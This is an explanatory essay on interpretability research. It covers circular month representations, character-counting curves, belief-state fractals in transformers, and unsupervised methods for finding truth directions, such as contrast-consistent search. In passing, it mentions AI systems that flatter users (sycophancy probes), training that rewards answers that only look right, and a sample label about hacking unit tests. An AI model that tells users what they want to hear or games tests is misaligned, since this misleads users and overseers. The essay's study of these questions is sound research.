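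But they had no access to the text that Mistral Large 2 was trained on, so they used the similarities between its activations in place of word counts. The result shows that the activations are roughly symmetric, but not that the text made them so. The same is true of ChordBERT. Storan and colleagues used the books to fill this gap for the stars, but they chose the four from 24 because their word counts tracked positions in the sky. In the Wikipedia text, which is 130 times as long, the correlation was only 0.01. They estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books would give a match as good as the model's. A large model could plausibly have been trained on that much, but nobody has checked.

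### Whether models use the circle

A circle could come from the training text without the model ever using it. Engels and colleagues asked models questions about weekdays and months, such as what day is two days from Monday. GPT-2 has the circles but got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two better models use the circle by changing a day's position on it to that of another day. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions to remove any other trace of the original day. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. Later parts of the model can therefore get the day from the circle.

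*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models, answers questions about months with ordinary addition instead of rotating around the circle as in the modular addition circuit. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this transfer produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time and never produced a month.

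A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, largely computes the sum. These neurons use waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a wave of period 12. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The circle of months is present where the model reads "August", but at the position where it produces the answer, a circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may compute the answer differently. Still, the case shows that one can predict the circle correctly and infer the wrong algorithm from it.

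There is also some doubt about whether positions between the days represent times. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's position towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving Wednesday halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

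This is compatible with the derivation. Symmetry under one-day shifts fixes the positions of seven points, and researchers draw the smooth curve through them.

### A curve for counting characters

The most detailed account of a model using a curve concerns a different quantity, the number of characters in a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives words and pieces of words as code numbers, without their lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the document's line length, and check whether the next word fits.

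Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Deleting those six dimensions had a large effect only where the next symbol was a line break. In one test, the line already contained 42 of the roughly 50 characters it had room for, and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activation with the average for a different count.

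They also found that some attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer, use this curve to compare the current count with the length of earlier lines, which a second curve represents. Each head rotates one curve relative to the other so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger line length. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone cannot do. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

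This account predicted a way to make the model fail. Some of the heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary text, the heads attended to both the marker and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. The symmetry of word counts gives no reason to look for these heads or to try that marker.

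The curve has ripples like those that Karkada and colleagues derive for calendar years, and they cite it as one of the phenomena their theory explains. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples differently. The model must distinguish 150 counts, and a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts distinct. This optimality explanation seems more natural here, because character counts are not words, and one cannot simply look up how often two of them occur together.

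The two explanations use the same mathematics. If the similarity between points depends only on their distance and decreases with it, the strongest dimensions are low-frequency waves, whether the similarities come from the text or from the requirements of the model's task. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence about where it came from.

### How close this comes to a principle theory

Of the neural network results so far, the derivation of the circle comes closest to what Einstein meant by a principle theory. Unlike the conservation laws and the theorem about modular addition, it starts from a measured regularity. It also gives definite information about what a network learns.

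The regularity is a property of text, not of networks, so to explain the vectors Karkada and colleagues also need to know how embeddings are trained. They use an earlier result that word2vec approximately solves the matching problem for M, and that gradient descent will very probably find the best solution. This part of the argument is an optimality explanation with unusually good support.

The derivation even needs a conservation law to get a circle. Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words, and the counts determine only the products of the two kinds. Rescaling one kind against the other could therefore turn the circle into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues assume that training starts with the two kinds in balance, and the conservation law then keeps them balanced.

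No such proof exists for language models. Similar shapes do appear in quite different systems, from word embeddings to Gemma and Mistral, which is reasonably good evidence that the details of the parts don't matter much. This is still weaker than the Carnot argument, which covers every engine.

The theory is also harder to refute than thermodynamics. Storan and colleagues say that many families of words will have no symmetry of this kind, so a family without the predicted shape would not by itself refute the theory. This isn't a serious weakness, because researchers can check the counts for symmetry separately, as they did for "may" and for the war years, rather than declaring it absent whenever a prediction fails. The theory would fail if a family had clearly symmetric counts but the wrong geometry in its word embeddings.

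## Tracking a hidden process: geometry predicted from optimal prediction

The circle of months follows from how often words occur near each other, regardless of their order. To predict the next word well, a model also has to use word order and often infer something the text never states, such as whether a character is lying. The theory of optimal prediction specifies what a predictor must keep track of to do this. Researchers have used it to calculate the shape of a network's activations before looking at them.

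### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Suppose a dealer tosses one of two coins, a fair coin and a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, the dealer has a 10% chance of secretly swapping the coins. The hidden state is the coin in the dealer's hand. An observer can't know which coin it is, but can keep a probability for each. These probabilities together are called a belief state.

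To update it, the observer needs a matrix T_x for each symbol x. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and ends up in state j. If η is the old belief state, written as a row, the new one is

η′ = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x).

For heads, the row for the fair coin is (0.45, 0.05) and the row for the biased coin is (0.09, 0.81). An observer who starts at 50% for each coin and sees heads gets ηT_x = (0.27, 0.43). The two entries sum to 0.70, which is the probability of heads. Dividing each entry by 0.70 gives 39% for the fair coin and 61% for the biased one. If the next toss lands tails, the probabilities become 71% for the fair coin and 29% for the biased one, because the biased coin rarely lands tails.

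The belief state contains everything in the past tosses that helps to predict future ones. So if two histories imply different probabilities for future tosses, a predictor that carries all its memory forward in one internal state must end up in a different state after each to predict optimally, however it works inside. Transformers can look back at every earlier symbol, so this theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The claim that they store belief states anyway is a hypothesis.

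### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this hypothesis with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the letter of the resulting state 85% of the time and each other letter 7.5% of the time.

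A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If the probabilities start out equal, the letter A followed by B changes them to 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. B followed by A gives 59% for A, 36% for B and 5% for C.

Each of the three letters squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards that letter's corner. The next letter does the same to all three copies, and so on. The set of all possible belief states is therefore a fractal, which one can calculate from the process alone.

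Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next letter in sequences of ten letters. They ran every possible sequence through it, calculated the exact belief state for each, and used linear regression to find the flat projection of the 64-dimensional final activations that best matched these belief states. The projection showed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

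They also checked that the regression was not forcing the data into the desired shape. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the projection to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different sequences, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear formula converts Mess3's belief states into next-letter probabilities and back. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore show the same fractal.

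Shai and colleagues' second process doesn't have this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but the distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

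This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. That is consistent with the theory, which doesn't specify where in the network the belief state should be. But the freedom to look in several places also makes the theory harder to refute.

The theory also does not explain why the representation is linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly in its activations. Optimal prediction determines what information a network needs, but something about training must account for the linear format.

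### A good fit to directions the network ignores

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses the belief states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same trained Mess3 network. They shifted its activations along the directions that regression had found and checked whether its predictions changed to match the new belief state.

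The predictions hardly changed. Ordinary regression had found a plane in which the activations barely vary. That plane was at 89.8° to the one Emneby and colleagues found by searching directly for directions that control the output.

The reason is a known weakness of regression. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the weight that regression assigns is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

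where n is the number of data points and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. A direction with almost no variance can then get an enormous weight, even if it has only a slight relationship to the belief state.

With a suitable penalty, regression found a different plane, 28.9° from the controlling one. Belief states were decoded from this plane about 40 times less accurately, but the error in the predictions after an intervention was about 110 times smaller. So the network does use something like the belief plane, although the original method did not find it. Cross-validation and shuffling could not have revealed this failure, because the directions the network ignores also contain information about the belief states. The interventions also can't distinguish belief states from next-letter probabilities, since the two are equivalent in Mess3.

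Decoding can succeed without any learning. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and decoded the belief states with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. Decoding from an untrained transformer, or from a list of the last four symbols, worked about as well. A network with random weights still mixes recent symbols into its activations, and those symbols are often enough to estimate the hidden state. The fractal in Shai and colleagues' network emerged gradually, which is some evidence against this explanation in their case, but Abdullah X's result shows why an untrained network is an important control.

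### What attention can add up

The exact update is recursive, because each belief state depends on the one before. Attention instead processes all positions in parallel. A head in the first layer takes one vector from each earlier symbol, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The vector for a symbol can depend on the symbol and its position, but not on the symbols before it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, added this limit to the theory. Their constrained belief starts with the probability of each state before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

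Pr(state) + Σ [Pr(state | one symbol) − Pr(state)].

In Mess3, let x be the probability of moving from one hidden state to each of the others. Each step multiplies any departure from equal probabilities by 1 − 3x, because the hidden state may have changed. A letter n places back therefore contributes (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as much as the newest one.

Take x = 0.15, and suppose each state emits its own letter 60% of the time. A new A raises the probability of state A by 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. An A one place back adds 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.15. The sums come close to the exact probabilities after a few letters but drift away in long runs:

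| Letters seen | Exact probability of state A | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A long run of A | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum is too high for the long run of As because it counts each A as new evidence, even though the earlier As had already made the next one likely.

The theory therefore predicts two different fractals in a one-layer transformer, one straight after attention and another at the end of the layer. Piotrowski and colleagues trained such networks on many versions of Mess3 and found both. They plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation, which can be found without using the belief states. With the settings in the table, two of these directions accounted for 89% of the variation after attention. This method makes it much less likely that the shapes came from fitting the activations to the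 belief states.

### From the constraint to the circuit

The derivation goes from the data to the parts of the network in four steps:

1. The process that generates the data determines the exact belief states. If the network predicts optimally, these give the final geometry.
2. Attention can only add up separate contributions, which gives the intermediate geometry.
3. Matching this sum to the formula for an attention head restricts the head's weights and vectors. The weight on a given letter must shrink by the factor 1 − 3x with each new letter, whatever the letters are. All the vectors that the head writes for the letter A must be parallel, and their lengths must be inversely proportional to the attention that A receives from the next position.
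4. Attention weights cannot be negative. If x is more than 1/3, however, 1 − 3x is negative, so the contribution of a letter has to change sign at every step. A single head can't do this, but two heads can if they write in opposite directions.

The fourth step is easiest to see at x = 0.5, where the process never stays in the same state, so evidence for A now is evidence against A at the next step. In this case, networks with one head failed to form the right geometry. Networks with two heads formed it, and the computation was split between the heads as predicted.

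The trained networks also had the predicted vectors and attention weights, with some exceptions. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The intermediate geometry fitted best when each state emitted its own letter 20% to 60% of the time.

The constraint does not determine the whole mechanism. After attention, a layer of neurons turns the sum into something close to the exact belief state. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that this layer stretches some regions and compresses others, but they have no equation for this transformation. The theory determines how the attention weights relate to one another but not all of their values, and it does not explain why gradient descent finds this circuit.

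This is a good example of a principle guiding the search for a mechanism. But the researchers noticed the decay of the attention weights in trained networks before they derived it, so the decay is a weaker test than the need for a second head or the relation between the heads' vectors and weights. The explanation also mixes Einstein's two kinds, because it combines optimal prediction, which doesn't refer to parts, with the limit on attention, which is a fact about a part that people designed.

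### When the best predictor is not what training finds

The theory describes a network that predicts as well as possible, so it is an optimality explanation. Researchers can check this assumption, at least in these experiments, because they know the process and can calculate the lowest possible loss. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, the belief geometry became more accurate as the loss approached this value.

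But even a network that ends up near the optimum may take a route the theory doesn't predict. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running at once. Each process has a three-dimensional state. A joint representation of every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations would need only 5 × 2 = 10. The network received a single symbol for each combination of outputs, with no sign that there were five processes. About 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in its activations, and it represented the processes in nearly perpendicular planes.

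Representing the processes separately doesn't worsen predictions when the processes are independent. The researchers therefore replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and separate representations make predictions worse. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks' predictions improved.

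A theory based only on the best predictor would miss the preference for separate representations. This preference probably matters more for large language models, since nobody trains them until their predictions stop improving.

### Language models that read hidden Markov data

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models not trained on these processes. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language model had to work out the process from the prompt as well as track its hidden state. Its predictions typically stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

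The researchers could then decode the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could account for. Inserting a different belief state in the last third of the layers shifted the predictions to match it, while inserting a random one did not.

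These results are more convincing than decoding alone, but the effect on predictions could still come from the part of the belief state that determines the next letter. Balcells and colleagues did not establish whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. They also selected processes that the models could predict well.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion from similar experiments. They compared language models with several known prediction methods and found that no single method matched the models everywhere. The best overall description was a "soft n-gram", which predicts the next symbol from a limited window of recent ones. They concluded that language models don't carry out optimal recursive inference, even where a longer memory would improve their predictions.

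They also found belief states that a model did not use. In OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, they could decode the belief state accurately, but replacing the entire activation at that point with one from another sequence did not produce the expected change in the prediction. The same was true of the earliest layers of the larger Qwen-3-1.7B for one kind of process. But changing the exact belief state in later layers did steer the predictions, so the interventions don't cleanly rule out the exact belief state in favour of soft n-grams.

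The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. Piotrowski and colleagues' constrained belief is also a sum of separate contributions from past symbols. With the settings in the table above, a letter eight places back counts less than 1% as much as the newest, so the sum is effectively a window of recent letters. Balcells and colleagues' main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. The remaining dispute is whether later layers turn such a sum into a proper belief state, as the layer of neurons does in the Mess3 networks.

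The representation can also be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution. Its activations for different averages lay on a curve. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the predicted numbers were much too spread out by the time the average reached 500. Moving along the curve largely avoided this. Linear regression can therefore miss part of the geometry even when a model represents its uncertainty.

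### Ordinary text

Nobody knows what hidden process generates ordinary text. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) notes that a hidden Markov model can describe any source of text if it is allowed infinitely many states, so calling the process a hidden Markov model doesn't narrow the possibilities. The full set of belief states for natural language would also have far more dimensions than a language model's activations. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that the language model would have to compress this set, but their theory doesn't predict how.

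One way around this is to hide a known process in realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden state was the direction in use, which stayed the same for about 20 words or word pieces on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours in a ring of the eight.

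Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on this text and decoded the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random scored 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning how they follow one another.

The average activations for the eight states also contained a ring in the correct order. Just after a change, the activations may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and those traces alone would produce a ring. To rule this out, Jerpelea recalculated the averages using only the text before the first change in each document. The ring was no longer the most prominent pattern, but it still explained 38% of the variation, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.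 In the control networks, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. This suggests that the order in which hidden states follow one another can shape a model's geometry, much as word counts do for the months. Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses the ring.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The process that generates such text is unknown, so Levinson could not predict a particular shape and instead looked for groups of features whose activations filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did on at least one of two sets of examples. None of the three comparison groups, made from random features, passed this test.

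Steering gave weaker results. Levinson pushed the model towards different corners and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected, but most real groups scored no better than the random groups. Only one group both passed the prediction test and scored higher than every random group. It seems to distinguish first, second and third person, although the judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson says these results do not confirm belief tracking, because no text has reliable labels for such hidden states that the geometry could be checked against.

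## Finding what a model holds true: when a consistency condition is too weak

Truth is a hidden property that people can label, at least for simple statements such as "cats are mammals". They can't label answers to questions that nobody can answer yet. A model's own answers are not a safe substitute for labels, because models learn from text full of misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward answers that only look right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems by reading answers from a model's activations, without using labels or the model's output. They relied mainly on the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

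### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. To remove the effect of the last word, the most obvious difference between the two texts, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, then gives each text a number between 0 and 1.

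If p⁺ and p⁻ are the numbers for "Yes" and "No", training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency. A probe could satisfy it by giving every text 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two numbers towards 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if the probe gave both texts 0.5, and 0 if it gave them 1 and 0. The researchers answer the question by averaging 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 85%.

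Swapping the two numbers in every pair would not change the CCS loss, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. When they put wrong answers into the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Probes trained on one kind of task usually worked on others. These results looked like good evidence that the constraint picked out something like knowledge, and they argued that few other features were likely to satisfy the constraint.

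### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails. A probe can use any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question contains the letter z. It gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for questions with a z, and does the reverse for all other questions. Every pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero, and a probe that answered every question correctly could not get a lower one.

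They proved a similar result for imperfect probes. Reversing a probe's outputs on any chosen questions, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, does not change the consistency term. The original confidence term changes only because it rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Once that asymmetry is corrected, the reversal does not change the total loss.

These proofs establish which probes would score well, but not which ones training finds. CCS normally uses linear probes, and a linear probe may be unable to pick out questions containing a z. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

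In one experiment, each pair of texts contained the same film review, called "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts. To satisfy the condition using the added word, a probe had to score "positive" above "negative" before "Banana" and below it before "Shed". Detecting "Banana" alone would not be enough, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, did this perfectly, but the probes were no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive or negative.

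Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with a randomly chosen sentence, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. As the researchers acknowledge, the probes may only have detected whether the label matched the word in Alice's sentence, so the result does not show that the model represents her beliefs.

A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's answer to the final question. In the examples before it, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

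A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant to this failure, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the constraint didn't identify them.

### What the two terms contribute

Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method that ignores the consistency condition. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method was 70.1% accurate, only about one point below CCS.

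Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the condition more directly by removing one term of the loss at a time. They used Llama-2-7b, a small language model, and five datasets on which CCS works well:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
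| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term does badly alone because a probe can satisfy it without tracking truth. A probe that uses a direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text about 0.5, so the two values in every pair add up to about 1. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. In these datasets, the texts in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, so one of those directions tends to track truth.

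On COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, several features satisfied the consistency condition. Schouten and Bloem measured consistency relative to how much the activations vary, which let them rank all the directions that satisfy the condition. The top direction mostly tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, and it was right about 53% of the time. The second was right 70% of the time. Researchers can use the ranking to see that several features fit, but not to identify which one is truth.

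A constraint can explain a result only as far as it rules out the alternatives. The two principles of relativity rule out every length except 0.8 m for a metre rod moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. Ten yes–no questions give twenty statements, a "yes" and a "no" for each question, and there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them true or false. Requiring exactly one true statement per question still leaves 2¹⁰ (1,024) labellings, of which only one is correct. Each further question doubles the number left.

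The premise is also weaker than Einstein's. It comes from a rule for coherent beliefs, not from observations of many networks, and using it assumes that a model stores its knowledge in a form that satisfies the rule.

### Top-down without a principle

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues call top-down, does not need such a rule. They contrast it with explaining networks by circuits, an approach they doubt can ever fully succeed, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers.

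To find a direction for truthfulness, they ask a model how truthful each statement in a set is, compute the differences between pairs of activations at the last position, and take the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

This is very close to the simpler method that Burns and colleagues tried, and roughly equivalent to CCS without the consistency condition. CCS is also top-down, but it starts from that general condition, so a top-down method may or may not be based on a principle. In Burns and colleagues' tests, the condition added about one percentage point.

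Zou and colleagues rely more on testing the direction after finding it. They test whether the direction predicts the concept, whether changing the activation along it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it worsens performance, and whether putting it back restores performance. Most of their experiments are of the first two kinds. On the hardest version of TruthfulQA, the largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time when judged by its ordinary probabilities. Accuracy rose to 59.2% when the model was asked to rate how true each answer was, and to as much as 69.8% when the direction was used instead. Directions from three different sets of examples gave similar results.

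Interventions are an important improvement on CCS because they can show when the model does not use a direction. They can't establish that a direction represents truth, because changing a direction for Alice's opinion might also change the output. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of calculation, based on the direction of greatest variation, picked out "Banana" and Alice's stated opinion. Zou and colleagues also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

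Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of a trait. They collect activations from responses with and without the trait, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average with the trait − average without it.

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations move along v. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that subtraction might correct unwanted personality changes after further training. Researchers later extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales, and combined them to control several traits at once. But the method doesn't predict which traits will have a usable direction.

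### One direction for truth, or several

If a model had a single direction for truth, a probe trained on labeled simple facts should also work on other material. Recent tests of this have given conflicting results. They mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

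*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes usually failed on tasks other than the one they were trained on. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. That term is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be much closer to 90°. Still, probes transferred only when their directions were similar. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

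*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on and transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types, and probes trained on an unusual kind of lying, in which expectations are inverted, scored only about 0.28 on those five types. Sycophancy and the other types were more closely aligned in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so that training seems to have reduced the alignment. Whether a model has one truth direction may therefore depend on which kinds of falsehood one includes and how the model was trained.

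What a probe detects also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not" and applied them to negated ones. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without "not", but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones. We would expect this if the probes tracked whether the claim would be true without the "not". Such a probe would rate "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as equally true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

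The negation condition is too weak to find a probe, but it is a reasonable test for one found in another way. If a probe gives both statements about Paris 0.9, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, so the probe fails the test, as it should. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama-2-7b for whether a statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains a "not".

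### Stronger conditions

An additional condition can sometimes rule out a rival. Burns and colleagues describe how one could in principle use statements joined by "and" to tell which end of a CCS probe means "true". "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and swapping "true" and "false" everywhere would break this rule. Schouten and Bloem mention a 2024 method by Nora Belrose and colleagues that also requires paraphrases to get similar scores, which should exclude features that depend on the exact wording.

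Neither condition would exclude Alice's opinions, which can be perfectly logical and stay the same when the question is paraphrased. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods. Predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different people, political groups and cultures believe, and many of those sets of beliefs are about as consistent as the truth.

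Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different kind of condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction, and gives each set the score

α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, they show the model all the labelled examples except one, record the log-probability it gives to the missing label, and add up the results for every example. If the model has seen that "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled true, for instance, it should find "true" a likely label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and repairs contradictions as it goes. The researchers then train the model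 on the labels it has produced.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

This comparison of the two conditions is confounded because CCS only fits a probe while ICM retrains the model. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's performance to mutual predictability. Removing the logical checks often left the best accuracy unchanged, but made the search more likely to give every example the same label.

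They also found that ICM did no better than guessing when they defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Coherence could not reveal this preference because the model had no reason to associate mentioning the sun with good poetry.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do nearly as well. They had a model label some examples, added those labels to the next prompt, repeated the process and removed contradictions. Training on the results closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. The logical checks were among the most useful steps, so consistency can help when a model's answers are already fairly good.

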